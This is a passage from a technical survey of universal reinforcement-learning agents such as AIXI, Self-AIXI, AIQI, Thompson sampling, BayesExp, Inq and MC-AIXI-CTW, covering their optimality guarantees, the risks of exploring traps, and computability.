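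Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's under an assumption that excludes such cases. The assumption is that, on average, the agent's shortfall from the best value is only slightly larger after any other action than after its own (at most about 11% larger for γ = 0.9). They conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in exotic classes of environments.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, regard the assumptions in this proof as unjustified. They let Self-AIXI take a random action with a small probability τ, and prove that it then comes close to the best value without those assumptions. In the rounds with two levers, the agent would sometimes start with *a* by chance and usually choose the better lever next. ζ would learn this, and the estimate for starting with *a* would rise to nearly 1.245.

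Catt and colleagues also compared practical approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three environments and equally well in two. This suggests that an agent can replace some planning with predictions of its own behaviour, although five environments are a small test.

### Predicting returns directly

Both agents still need a model of the environment. Kim and Lee designed an agent called AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction) that works without one. It learns to predict how much reward will follow an action, without predicting the observations in between.

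AIQI works with *returns*, the discounted sums of the next H rewards, which it scales to lie between 0 and 1 and rounds down to a multiple of 1/M. Its candidates are *return-predictors*. Each of them gives, for every history and action, a probability for each possible return. A Bayesian mixture ψ of these candidates gains experience in the usual way, by shifting weight towards those that predicted past returns well. The estimated value of an action is the average return under ψ:

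Q̂(h,a) = the sum, over all possible returns z, of z · ψ(z|ha)

AIQI takes the action with the highest estimate, except that it chooses at random with a small probability τ.

The agent can't learn from the previous cycle's return yet, because that return includes rewards it hasn't received. AIQI therefore uses N separate mixtures in rotation, where N is at least H, and each mixture handles only every Nth cycle. If H = 3 and N = 5, then in cycle 21 the agent uses the mixture that has learned from the returns of cycles 1, 6, 11 and 16. The latest of these depends on the rewards of cycles 16 to 18, which are all known. In cycle 22, the agent uses the mixture for cycles 2, 7, 12 and 17.

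The settings can be demanding. For γ = 0.9 and a loss of at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, Kim and Lee's optimality theorem requires returns over 66 cycles, at least 1,000 possible values for each return, at least 104 mixtures and a random action in at most one cycle in 1,000.

| Agent | What it keeps a distribution over | How it chooses an action |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Environments | Searches all future actions and percepts for the plan with the highest expected reward |
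| Self-AIXI | Environments, and its own possible policies | Takes the action with the highest value if it then behaves as it predicts |
| AIQI | Return-predictors | Takes the action with the highest predicted return, apart from occasional random actions |

An agent that learns about its own behaviour faces a new problem. The guarantees for AIXI's predictions require only that the true environment be among its candidates. Self-AIXI's candidate policies must also include the policy it actually follows, which depends on its predictions about all the candidates. AIQI has the same difficulty, since the returns it predicts depend on how it will act. Kim and Lee show that a suitable class of candidates exists, using a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

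The designs also differ in what they can learn from someone else's history. Suppose another player played thousands of rounds with the two levers and always chose which lever to pull second by flipping a coin. The player's total averaged 1.125 in rounds that started with a and 1.175 in rounds that started with b. An AIQI agent that learned from this record would start with b, because it would predict the returns the other player got. AIXI would use the record only to learn how the levers work, and would start with a.

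## Does a universal agent end up acting optimally?

AIXI eventually predicts the rewards of its own behaviour correctly, but in the example with two levers it could still pull the worse one forever. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what we ask of an agent that has to learn its environment. Researchers have proposed several standards. Most of them concern the gap

V*(hₜ) − V(hₜ)

between the best value attainable from the agent's current history and the value of the agent's own policy, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

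| Standard | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Bayes optimality | The policy has the highest value in the mixture ξ after every history |
| Pareto optimality | No other policy does at least as well in every candidate environment and better in one |
| Self-optimisation | The gap approaches 0 in every candidate, even if another policy produced the history |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The average of the gap over all cycles so far approaches 0 in every candidate |
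| Strong asymptotic optimality | The gap itself approaches 0 in every candidate |
| Sublinear regret | The total reward lost to the best policy grows more slowly than the number of cycles |

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, illustrate the two kinds of asymptotic optimality with an example in which one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and another does so with probability 1/3. Strong optimality requires the probability of choosing the better action to approach 1. Weak optimality requires only that the share of cycles in which the agent chooses it approach 1. An agent that takes the worse action only in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is therefore weakly but not strongly optimal. With γ = 0.9, the gap between its value and the optimal value is at least 0.033 in each of those cycles.

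No agent has sublinear regret in all environments, as the two-door example showed. AIXI is Bayes optimal by definition, but only relative to its own prior.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. In 2015, Leike and Hutter showed that every other policy is also Pareto optimal if the candidate environments include all computable ones.

Suppose a rival policy dominates π, meaning that it does at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then differ after some history that both can reach, and π must choose some action α there with a higher probability than the rival does. Consider an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever after α and 0 forever after any other action. π does better than the rival in this environment, which contradicts the assumption that the rival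 dominates π. The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action.

An agent that always pulls an empty lever is Pareto optimal, because in some environment that lever leads to heaven. Using a smaller class of environments doesn't necessarily change this, since the environment in the proof is just a finite-state POMDP.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

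Hutter had also conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. The proof, as Leike presents it, uses an environment with two actions. Action β gives a reward of 1/2, and action α starts a long walk without rewards. A walk that starts in cycle t takes up all but a fraction 1/t of the remaining discount weight.

Suppose AIXI started this walk infinitely often. Its true value at the start of each walk would be at most 1/t. Since AIXI eventually predicts its own rewards correctly, its estimate of this value would have to approach 0. But the estimate can't approach 0, because AIXI always has a plan worth at least w/2 in the mixture, where w is the environment's prior weight. The environment is deterministic, so its weight never drops below w, and always choosing β is worth 1/2 in it. If w is 1/1,000, this plan is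 worth at least 1/2,000, and AIXI can't keep starting walks long after cycle 2,000.

So there is a last cycle in which AIXI tries α. Another computable environment gives the same observations and rewards until then, but afterwards α leads to much higher rewards. AIXI never tries α again in that environment either, so its gap stays at 1/2 forever. Orseau called this the "good enough" effect, because the agent decides that its current strategy is good enough and that further exploration isn't worthwhile.

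The result holds for every prior that gives positive weight to all computable environments, so choosing a better prior does not remove the problem. A bad prior can stop AIXI from exploring at all.

### A prior that enforces a policy

Let π be any deterministic policy that a computer can carry out, however foolish. Leike and Hutter construct a *dogmatic prior* that makes AIXI follow it:

1. For each candidate ν, define a twin. The twin behaves exactly like ν while the agent acts as π would. After the first deviation, it gives a reward of 0 forever.
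2. Move nearly all of the weight of ν to its twin, and leave only a small fraction ε.

If ρ is the mixture of the twins, the new mixture is

ξ′ = ε · ξ + (1 − ε) · ρ

The twins are computable because π is, so they were already among AIXI's candidates. The new prior still gives every candidate some weight.

While the agent follows π, each candidate and its twin predict the same percepts, so no observation can shift weight between them. After any such history h, following π is worth Vξ(h), its value in the original mixture. Any other action is worth at most

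ε · 1 + (1 − ε) · 0 = ε

AIXI therefore does what π would do as long as Vξ(h) is greater than ε.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and π always pulls lever b, which gives a reward of 0.6 per cycle. AIXI then never tries lever a, even if the original prior gave a weight of 0.99 to the environment where a is better. If lever b stopped giving reward, AIXI would eventually expect less than 0.01 from it and would have little to lose by trying something else. The prior can keep AIXI on a bad policy, but only if that policy keeps producing some reward.

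A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do worse than chance. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, the prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right. That policy earns an average of 1/3 per bit, while guessing with a coin would earn 1/2.

For an agent with a fixed lifetime, Leike also constructs an *indifference prior*. If there are two actions, the universal computer puts a random string of bits in front of each program and uses it to decide which of the agent's actions to swap for the other one. Whatever the agent does, the program is equally likely to receive either action. The expected rewards then don't depend on the agent's behaviour, so every policy is Bayes optimal.

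### Would a natural universal machine help?

One reply is that these priors come from contrived programming languages, and that a natural universal machine would exclude them. Leike agrees that the machines he constructed are unnatural and hopes they can guide the search for a better one, but he found no satisfactory definition of a natural machine. In 2010, Müller looked for a stable distribution over universal machines, based on how likely they are to simulate one another given the lengths of the translators between them, but no such distribution exists.

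One could instead require short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and some reference machine. Leike objects that this only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine. The requirement also might not exclude all dogmatic priors. Running ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine takes only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or 10 bits for ε = 1/1,000. The translator in the other direction has to describe π, but the description is short for a policy such as "always pull b".

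A poor choice of the programming language that defines the prior does not permanently harm a predictor, because a predictor observes every outcome. It can permanently harm AIXI, which observes only what follows the actions it takes, because a dogmatic prior keeps it from taking the actions that would correct its beliefs.

Leike concludes that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or depends on the prior, and that AIXI is therefore a relative theory of intelligence. A convincing account of which machines are natural would weaken the argument from dogmatic priors, but it would not answer Orseau's result, which also holds for natural priors.

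### Where AIXI does become optimal

In a smaller class of environments, a Bayesian agent may do much better. Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, then the Bayesian agent whose candidates are that class is self-optimising too. Call the self-optimising policy p. After any history h,

w(μ|h) · (the agent's gap in μ)
≤ the sum, over all candidates ν, of w(ν|h) · (the agent's gap in ν)
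≤ the sum, over all candidates ν, of w(ν|h) · (p's gap in ν)

The first inequality holds because gaps are never negative. The second holds because the Bayesian agent has the highest average value, and so the smallest average gap. The last sum approaches 0 because p is self-optimising. Since the weight of the true environment μ does not approach 0, the agent's gap in μ must approach 0.

This applies to finite ergodic MDPs if the effective horizon grows without limit. A policy can then forget everything it has learned and explore the whole MDP again in an ever smaller share of its horizon. With geometric discounting, the share doesn't shrink, and a dogmatic prior can again prevent the agent from exploring.

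The class of all computable environments has no self-optimising policy. If it had one, AIXI would be asymptotically optimal, which Orseau's result rules out.

### What no deterministic agent can achieve

Agents other than AIXI also fail. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) considered all deterministic policies in the class of deterministic computable environments and proved three negative results.

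First, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the discount is computable. The proof starts with an environment where action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and action "down" gives 0. A run of downs that takes up a quarter of the remaining discount weight lowers the agent's value by at least 1/8, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making such runs. Suppose it makes none after cycle T. A second environment is identical until T, but any later run of this length unlocks a reward of 1 for every further down. The agent never unlocks this reward and earns at most 1/2 per cycle, while always choosing down is worth at least 3/4, so the agent's value is at least 1/4 below optimal.

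Second, no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. If a program can calculate the agent's next action, an environment can run the same program and reward only the other actions. The agent then receives a reward of 0 in every cycle, although it could receive 1 each time by choosing a different action.

The third result is that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal if the weight of cycle t is 1/(t(t+1)). With these weights, the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. To find a hidden reward, the agent may have to explore from cycle t to cycle 2t. If it does this infinitely often, exploration keeps taking up a fixed share of its life and lowers its average value, but if it stops, it may miss the reward.

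With geometric discounting, weak optimality is possible. Lattimore and Hutter's agent keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts as if the first one that fits its history were true, though finding that environment is not computable. In cycle t, the agent also starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/t, lasting log t cycles. If the logarithm is natural, it explores in roughly 100 of the first million cycles. The bursts have to grow because a fixed length could be too short to reveal a mistake that matters within the agent's horizon. The random numbers make the policy stochastic, but Lattimore and Hutter say that a suitable fixed sequence can replace them.

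### Thompson sampling

All successful designs in this area explore again and again, for long enough to see what matters to the agent. *Thompson sampling*, which came from the study of simple choices between levers, does this without a separate exploration rule. In Leike's version, the agent repeats two steps:

1. Draw one environment at random, with each candidate's current weight as its probability.
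2. Follow the best policy for this environment for a whole effective horizon.

The fraction of discount weight that the horizon leaves out shrinks towards 0, so the agent plans more and more completely.

In the two-lever example with γ = 0.9 and a weight of 0.1 on environment G, where lever a is better, AIXI pulls b forever. Thompson sampling draws G once in ten draws on average, and then pulls a for 44 cycles if the horizon has to cover 99% of the discount weight. If G is true, the high rewards increase its weight and the agent draws it more often. If G is false, the agent receives 0.2 instead of 0.6 per cycle for those 44 cycles, after which G has almost no weight left.

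The same reasoning explains why Thompson sampling works more generally. An environment that predicts too much reward loses weight when the agent follows the best policy for that environment and earns less than predicted. An environment that predicts too little may keep its weight while the agent follows its best policy, as the pessimistic one does while the agent pulls b. It loses weight when the agent draws a better candidate and earns more than the pessimistic one predicted. The true environment keeps some weight, so the agent continues to draw it.

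Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal *in mean*, which means that its expected gap approaches 0, in every environment of any countable class and for any discount. Optimality in mean allows infinitely many serious mistakes if their probability approaches 0, whereas weak optimality allows them if the share of time they take up approaches 0. Neither implies the other. Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but Leike explicitly left that question open.

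Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal because it commits to a plan. In Leike's counterexample, the agent has to take α twice to test whether a hidden reward has become available. If there is no reward, it would be better to turn back after the first α, but the agent takes the second α anyway. With geometric discounting, the gap is then at least (γ − γ²)/2, or 0.045 for γ = 0.9. The agent has to repeat the test infinitely often because the reward might become available later.

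### From a small gap to low regret

Thompson sampling also has sublinear regret in recoverable environments if the discount is suitable. Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the environment and maximizes discounted reward can have linear regret, because it may accept a permanent loss later for a gain now, while regret weights all cycles equally.

Low regret does not imply a vanishing gap. An agent that takes the worse of two actions only in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has regret that grows logarithmically with time, but its gap doesn't approach 0.

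None of this guarantees that the agent learns at a reasonable speed. Leike compares Thompson sampling with a Bayes-optimal agent in a class of n environments with n + 1 levers. Lever 1 always gives a reward slightly below 1. In each environment, a different one of the other levers gives 1, and the rest give 0. If n is 100 and lever 1 gives 0.999, a Bayes-optimal agent with a horizon of 100 cycles keeps pulling lever 1 and loses 0.1 in total. Thompson sampling tries about 50 levers before it finds the best one, and loses about 50. Asymptotic optimality doesn't reflect this difference, because an agent can waste any finite number of cycles and still be asymptotically optimal.

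### Exploring to gain information

Other agents explore in order to learn which environment they are in. They measure how much an observation changes their weights. If further percepts h′ change the weight of each candidate from w(ν|h) to w(ν|hh′), the *information gain* is

the sum, over all candidates ν, of w(ν|hh′) · log [w(ν|hh′) / w(ν|h)]

When environment G has a weight of 0.1, one pull of lever a has an expected information gain of about 0.14 bits. Lever b has none, because it gives the same reward in both environments. An agent that maximizes expected information gain therefore pulls a, but AIXI never would.

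*BayesExp*, which Lattimore and Hutter designed and Leike revised, normally acts like AIXI. When the largest expected information gain over an effective horizon exceeds a threshold, it explores by following the most informative policy for that whole horizon. The threshold falls towards 0 over time, but exploration still becomes rarer if the prior has finite entropy, because only a finite amount of information can be gained. BayesExp is weakly optimal if the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age and the threshold falls slowly enough.

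BayesExp explores more thoroughly than Thompson sampling, which follows only policies that are best in some candidate environment. BayesExp learns what any course of action would lead to, including many that could never be worth taking.

The first agent with a proof of strong optimality in all computable environments, including random ones, was *Inq*, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, require only that its horizon stay bounded, as it does with geometric discounting. Inq considers exploratory "expeditions" of every length m. Each expedition is the m-cycle plan with the highest expected information gain from its starting point. In each cycle, the probability of taking the next action of a given expedition is the smaller of

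1 / (m²(m + 1)) and η · (the expedition's expected information gain)

where η is a constant. The rest of the time, Inq takes the same action as AIXI.

An expedition of m cycles that is under way can have started in the current cycle or in any of the m − 1 cycles before it. The first expression therefore limits the total probability for expeditions of length m to 1/(m(m+1)), which is 1/2 for one cycle, 1/6 for two and 1/12 for three. The limits for all lengths add up to 1.

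Unlike Thompson sampling and BayesExp, Inq decides in every cycle whether to continue an expedition. To complete a three-cycle expedition, it has to choose that expedition three times in a row, each time with a probability of at most 1/36. This makes exploration slow, but because Inq is never committed to a long expedition, its value does not drop each time it begins one.

### How Inq fits with the impossibility result

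A deterministic agent that is almost optimal when choosing between up and down must eventually make its last long run of downs. The proof places the hidden reward just after that point. Inq has no such predetermined point because it explores at random. An agent's probability of exploring can approach 0 without the agent ever ceasing to explore. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t in cycle t does so infinitely often, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. The agent's value averages over its future random choices, so a small chance of a detour that loses reward lowers the value only slightly.

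Inq is also more likely to explore when there is more left to learn. If the hidden reward is available, the environment that contains it keeps at least its prior weight until Inq tests it, so the expected information gain stays above some positive number and Inq eventually completes the necessary expedition. If there is no reward, each failed test leaves less to learn and Inq explores less. Cohen and colleagues show that every expedition's information gain approaches 0, so Inq's predictions for all courses of action within any fixed horizon become accurate.

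Exploring with probability 1/t in cycle t, without regard for information, would not be enough. Cohen and colleagues (2020) point out that the agent might miss something that is visible only at increasingly rare moments. If an action has an unusual effect only in cycles 2, 4, 8 and so on, the chances of exploring in those cycles add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so the agent will probably only ever explore in one or two of them.

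| Agent | How it explores | Result in general environments |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Only if the expected reward justifies it | Not asymptotically optimal |
| Thompson sampling | Follows the best policy for a randomly drawn candidate | Optimal in mean |
| BayesExp | For a whole horizon, if it expects to learn enough | Weakly optimal if the horizon grows slowly enough |
| Inq | At random, with a probability that depends on information gain | Strongly optimal if the horizon is bounded |
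| AIQI | Takes a random action with a fixed small probability | Gap eventually at most ε, if it has a grain of truth |

### A small gap without a model of the environment

AIQI, which predicts returns instead of percepts, meets a slightly weaker standard. Kim and Lee prove that for any ε > 0, AIQI can be configured so that, with probability 1, its gap eventually stays at or below ε. The gap may not shrink to zero, because AIQI never reduces its rate of random actions.

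The proof starts from small improvements. AIQI's return predictions become accurate, so it eventually has almost nothing to gain by changing a single action and then continuing as usual. The gap compares it with a policy that may change every action, but Kim and Lee bound this larger difference. For any number of cycles L, the gap is at most

γᴸ + the discounted sum, over the next L cycles, of what one changed action would gain on average

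The average here covers futures in which the agent acts differently from usual, so AIQI's predictions have to be accurate for those futures too. Its random actions ensure this by giving every sequence of L actions a positive probability. With γ = 0.9 and L = 39, the first term is below 0.02.

The theorem requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that AIQI's candidates include the correct return-predictor for its own behaviour. If this condition holds throughout a class of environments, AIQI also comes within ε of the highest value in any mixture of that class, so it approximates AIXI's Bayes optimality. But it is not self-optimising. Kim and Lee construct a case in which a self-optimising policy exists, but AIQI learns from another policy's history and fails, as it did with the coin-flipping player's record.

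### When exploration destroys the agent

Like sample complexity, asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid traps, because once the agent is in a trap, the gap between its policy's value and the optimal value is 0. Leike adds that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore traps, since any of them might contain a hidden reward.

Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem about any event, including the agent's destruction. They assume the environment contains no heaven, meaning that no course of action brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to 1. If the agent is strongly optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

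An event remains *accessible* if a recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring, and following some computable policy for k cycles in that situation would cause the event with a probability above some fixed ε. A strongly optimal agent has to try such a policy infinitely often. If it stopped, it could not rule out that the policy had begun to lead to much higher rewards, as with the long runs of downs. Each attempt has at least an ε chance of causing the event. If ε is 0.01, the agent has at most a 37% chance of avoiding the event over 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance over 1,000.

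The assumption about heaven matters because an agent that already gets nearly the highest possible reward has no reason to look for more. Cohen and colleagues report that their results apply to all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption.

They call an agent *incapacitated* if it can no longer bring about its own destruction. The word would be odd for a chess program, but a person or an autopilot that lost every means of self-destruction would also lose many ordinary abilities. How much an agent loses when it can no longer destroy itself therefore depends on the environment. The theorem also doesn't give a time by which the agent is destroyed, which might be long after any period that its designers care about.

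The result applies to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. One way to avoid it is to assume that the environment is ergodic, as much of reinforcement learning does. Cohen and colleagues warn that this assumption may have misled researchers, because methods that ignore permanent damage can fail catastrophically where such damage is possible. Another would be to promise the agent nearly maximal rewards forever, but an agent that recognised this could stop exploring, which would amount to freezing its policy.

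They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to let the mentor choose the next action when it expects to gain more information by doing so. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help approaches 0. In a simple environment with permanent mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. Its guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, because Mentee may never discover a reward that the mentor would not look for. Mentee is also only as safe as the mentor's exploration.

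A *pessimistic* agent would judge each policy by its value in the worst candidate environment it still considers plausible. In the lever example, a could give an average reward as low as 0.2 and b always gives 0.6, so this agent would pull b forever. The same caution would protect the agent if pulling a could destroy it. A pessimistic agent is therefore, by design, not asymptotically optimal, and it may need a mentor to discover that an unfamiliar action is safe.

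## Can a universal agent be computed or approximated?

No computer can evaluate AIXI's sum over all programs exactly, but a computer can approximate some uncomputable quantities more closely than others. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) works out how closely a computer can approximate AIXI. Other researchers have built working agents that imitate AIXI with much smaller classes of environments.

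### Degrees of uncomputability

A number is *computable* if a program can calculate it to any desired precision. It is *limit computable* if a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to it, even if nobody can tell how close the latest guess is.

For example, no program can decide for every program p whether p ever stops. But a computer can run p and guess "no" until p stops, then switch to "yes". The guess changes at most once and is eventually right, so the question is limit computable. While the guess is "no", though, it might still change.

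The *arithmetical hierarchy* sorts questions by how many alternations of "there is" and "for all" it takes to reduce them to checks that a computer can do:

| Level | Form of the question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ₁ (computable) | A program always finds the answer | Does p stop within 1,000 steps? |
| Σ₁ | Is there an x that passes a check? | Does p ever stop? |
| Π₁ | Do all x pass a check? | Does p run forever? |
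| Δ₂ (limit computable) | A program's guesses eventually settle on the answer | Does p stop while q runs forever? |
| Π₂ | Is there, for every x, a y that passes a check? | Does p stop on every input? |

Δ₂ is the highest level that an ordinary computer can approach. Levels Δ₃ and Δ₄ require a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions such as whether a given program stops. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be limit computable to be useful as a guide to practical research.

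The universal mixture's predictions meet this standard. The prediction for the next percept is one sum of program weights divided by another. A computer can approximate both sums from below, but the ratio of the approximations may rise or fall as they improve.

### Why AIXI is not computable

If a program could compute AIXI's actions, an environment could run the same program and use its output to keep the agent's reward low, as in the proof that no computable deterministic policy is weakly optimal. For example, the environment could give a reward of 0 until the agent deviates from AIXI's policy, and 1 from then on.

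AIXI would learn to expect only zeros, so its estimate of its own value would approach 0. But as in Orseau's proof, the environment would keep at least its prior weight w, so the value of deviating would always be at least w in the mixture. AIXI would therefore have to deviate from its own policy, a contradiction. Leike and Hutter prove this for every universal computer that could define the prior.

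For some universal computers, even an agent that only comes close to AIXI's value is uncomputable. Let one environment have a weight of 1/2 and all the others together 1/8. In the first, action α gives a reward of 1/2 forever. Action β gives 1 forever if a certain program stops, and otherwise the environment ends without paying anything. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, β is better by at least

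½ · 1 − ½ · ½ − 1/8 = 1/8

if the program stops, and α is better by at least 1/8 if it doesn't. An agent that always stays within 1/9 of the best value therefore has to choose correctly, and its choices answer the question of whether the program stops.

### Ties between actions

Limit-computable values don't always give a limit-computable policy. Suppose actions α and β are both worth exactly 0.5, and the guesses for α are 0.6, 0.45, 0.52, 0.49 and so on, while the guess for β stays at 0.5. The action with the higher guess then keeps changing. Choosing α in a tie doesn't help, because the computer can't determine whether the two values are equal or just very close. The exact policy can therefore be one level higher in the hierarchy than the values.

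The problem disappears if the agent accepts a small loss ε. For instance, it can keep its current choice unless another action looks better by more than a fixed margin. Once the estimates are accurate enough, the choice stops changing. Leike and Hutter instead round the values to a grid. They also show that ε can shrink to 0 at any computable rate as the agent gets older, so the limitation is minor.

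### Two definitions of value

AIXI's mixture is a semimeasure, so it gives some probability to the interaction ending. Hutter's original definition of value for an infinite future sums the total reward of every history of m cycles, weighted by its probability, and then lets m grow without limit. A history that ends drops out once m exceeds its length, along with all the reward it contained. Leike and Hutter call this the *iterative* value and propose the *recursive* value instead, which counts every reward the agent receives before the end.

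Suppose α gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and β gives 0.01 followed by zeros forever. The recursive value is higher for α than for β. The iterative value of α is 0, so an agent that uses the iterative value takes β and gives up 99% of the available reward.

The iterative value is also harder to compute. If rewards are never negative, looking further ahead can only add to the recursive sum, so a computer can approach it from below. In the iterative version, looking further ahead can also remove reward, because more histories may turn out to end. Computing it would require determining which environments go on forever. This is a Π₂ question, because an environment goes on forever if for every cycle there is a time by which it produces a percept.

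| Agent | Exactly the best action | Within ε of the best value |
|---|---|---|
| Knows a computable environment that never ends | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |
| AIXI, recursive value | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| AIXI, iterative value, fixed lifetime | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| AIXI, iterative value, infinite future | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |

These levels are upper bounds, so an agent could be easier to compute. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not limit computable only for the iterative value with an infinite future, and only for some universal computers, though their summary omits these conditions. In those cases, even an agent within ε of the best value has to decide Π₂ questions. For the recursive value, they show only that AIXI may have to decide Σ₁ questions, which a limit-computable agent can also do. This leaves open whether the exact recursive version is limit computable.

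Leike later modified BayesExp to obtain an agent that is both limit computable and weakly asymptotically optimal. But limit computability places no bound on running time, so the latest guess might be wrong for billions of years without any sign that it is wrong.

### AIXItl

Hutter also designed a computable agent called AIXItl. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) summarises it as running all programs shorter than l bits for less than t steps in each cycle. Each program is a candidate policy that also outputs an estimate of the reward it will receive. AIXItl takes the action of the program with the highest estimate.

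A bad program could output a very high estimate of its own value, so AIXItl accepts only programs that provably never overestimate their value. But a program may earn a great deal of reward even if this can't be proved, because any consistent, sufficiently strong system of axioms leaves some true statements about programs unprovable. So AIXItl need not behave more and more like AIXI as t and l increase.

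There are about 2ˡ programs shorter than l bits, so a cycle takes on the order of t · 2ˡ steps. If l is 50, the length of about six characters of text, and t is 10⁹, each action takes about 10²⁴ steps, or about 13 days on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second.

### Prediction by context-tree weighting

Veness and colleagues built an agent that runs on an ordinary workstation, usually called MC-AIXI-CTW. It replaces AIXI's programs with suffix trees, which predict the next bit of the history from the last few bits. If a zeros and b ones have followed a certain ending so far, the estimated probability that the next bit is 1 is

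(b + ½) / (a + b + 1)

The best tree is not known in advance, so the agent averages over all trees up to a maximum depth D, with more weight on smaller ones. There are 458,330 trees of depth 5 or less and about 2 × 10¹¹ of depth 6 or less. *Context-tree weighting* (CTW) calculates the exact average without going through the trees one by one.

It keeps a single large tree with a node for every ending of up to D bits, and each node counts the zeros and ones that have followed its ending. Let K be the probability that the estimator gives to the bits counted at a node. At the deepest level, the node's weighted probability P is K. At all other nodes, it is

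P = ½ · K + ½ · P₀ · P₁

where P₀ and P₁ belong to the two longer endings, with a 0 or a 1 in front. The two halves stand for the two possibilities that the correct tree stops at this ending or looks one bit further back.

In an example by Veness and colleagues, the depth is 2 and the history is 1001. The first two bits only serve as context. The third bit, 0, follows the ending 10, and the fourth bit, 1, follows the ending 00. Their formula gives these values:

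| Ending | Bits counted after the third bit | P | Bits counted after the fourth bit | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 00 | none | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0, 1 | 3/16 |
| Empty (the root) | 0 | 1/2 | 0, 1 | 5/32 |

The update starts at the ending 00 and works up to the root. For the ending 0, K is now ½ · ¼ = 1/8, so P = ½ · 1/8 + ½ · ½ · ½ = 3/16. The root also has K = 1/8. No bit has followed the ending 1 yet, so its P is 1, and the root's P is ½ · 1/8 + ½ · 3/16 · 1 = 5/32.

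Dividing the root's new value by its old one gives the probability with which the agent predicted the fourth bit:

(5/32) / (1/2) = 5/16

This lies between the predictions of different trees. A tree that ignores the context had only a single 0 as data, so it gave the next 1 a probability of 1/4. A tree that distinguishes 00 from 10 had no data on 00 and gave it 1/2. Trees of the second kind predicted better, so their share of the total weight rose from 1/4 to 2/5.

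Each update changes only D + 1 nodes per tree, and the computation it takes doesn't grow with the length of the history. The agent uses a separate context tree for each bit of the percept. It adds its own actions to the context but never predicts them, because only percepts count as evidence, as in AIXI's mixture.

### Planning by random simulation

Full expectimax would be far too slow, so MC-AIXI-CTW samples possible futures instead. Before each action, it runs many simulations with the following steps:

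1. Starting from the real history, choose a promising action, draw a percept from the context trees, and add both to an imagined history.
2. Repeat this until the imagined history is one that no earlier simulation has reached. From there, take random actions up to the planning horizon.
3. Add the simulated reward to the averages stored for every history and action along the way, and undo the changes to the context trees.

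The most promising action is the one with the highest

average reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, + C · √(log T / Tₐ)

where T is the number of simulations that have passed through this history, Tₐ is how many of them took action a, and C is a constant. Suppose C = 1 and, out of 100 simulations, 80 took α with an average of 0.6 and 20 took β with an average of 0.5. The scores are 0.84 and 0.98, so the next simulation takes β.

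With enough simulations, the averages approach the expectimax values. The context trees keep learning during a simulation, so in principle the agent also values actions for the information they provide. But in the experiments it planned only 2 to 12 cycles ahead, often too few for the benefits of exploration to appear. Veness and colleagues therefore made it take random actions during training, with a probability that fell over time.

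### Results on small games

They trained the agent on eight small tasks and then measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles without random actions. For comparison, they replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that tries each possible next action and assumes random actions afterwards.

| Task | Cycles covered by the context | Training cycles | Search time per action | Average reward | With the simpler planner |
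|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four cells | 11 | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 9 | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 9 | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 7 | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 24 | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 3 | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 5 | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
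| Kuhn poker | 5 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

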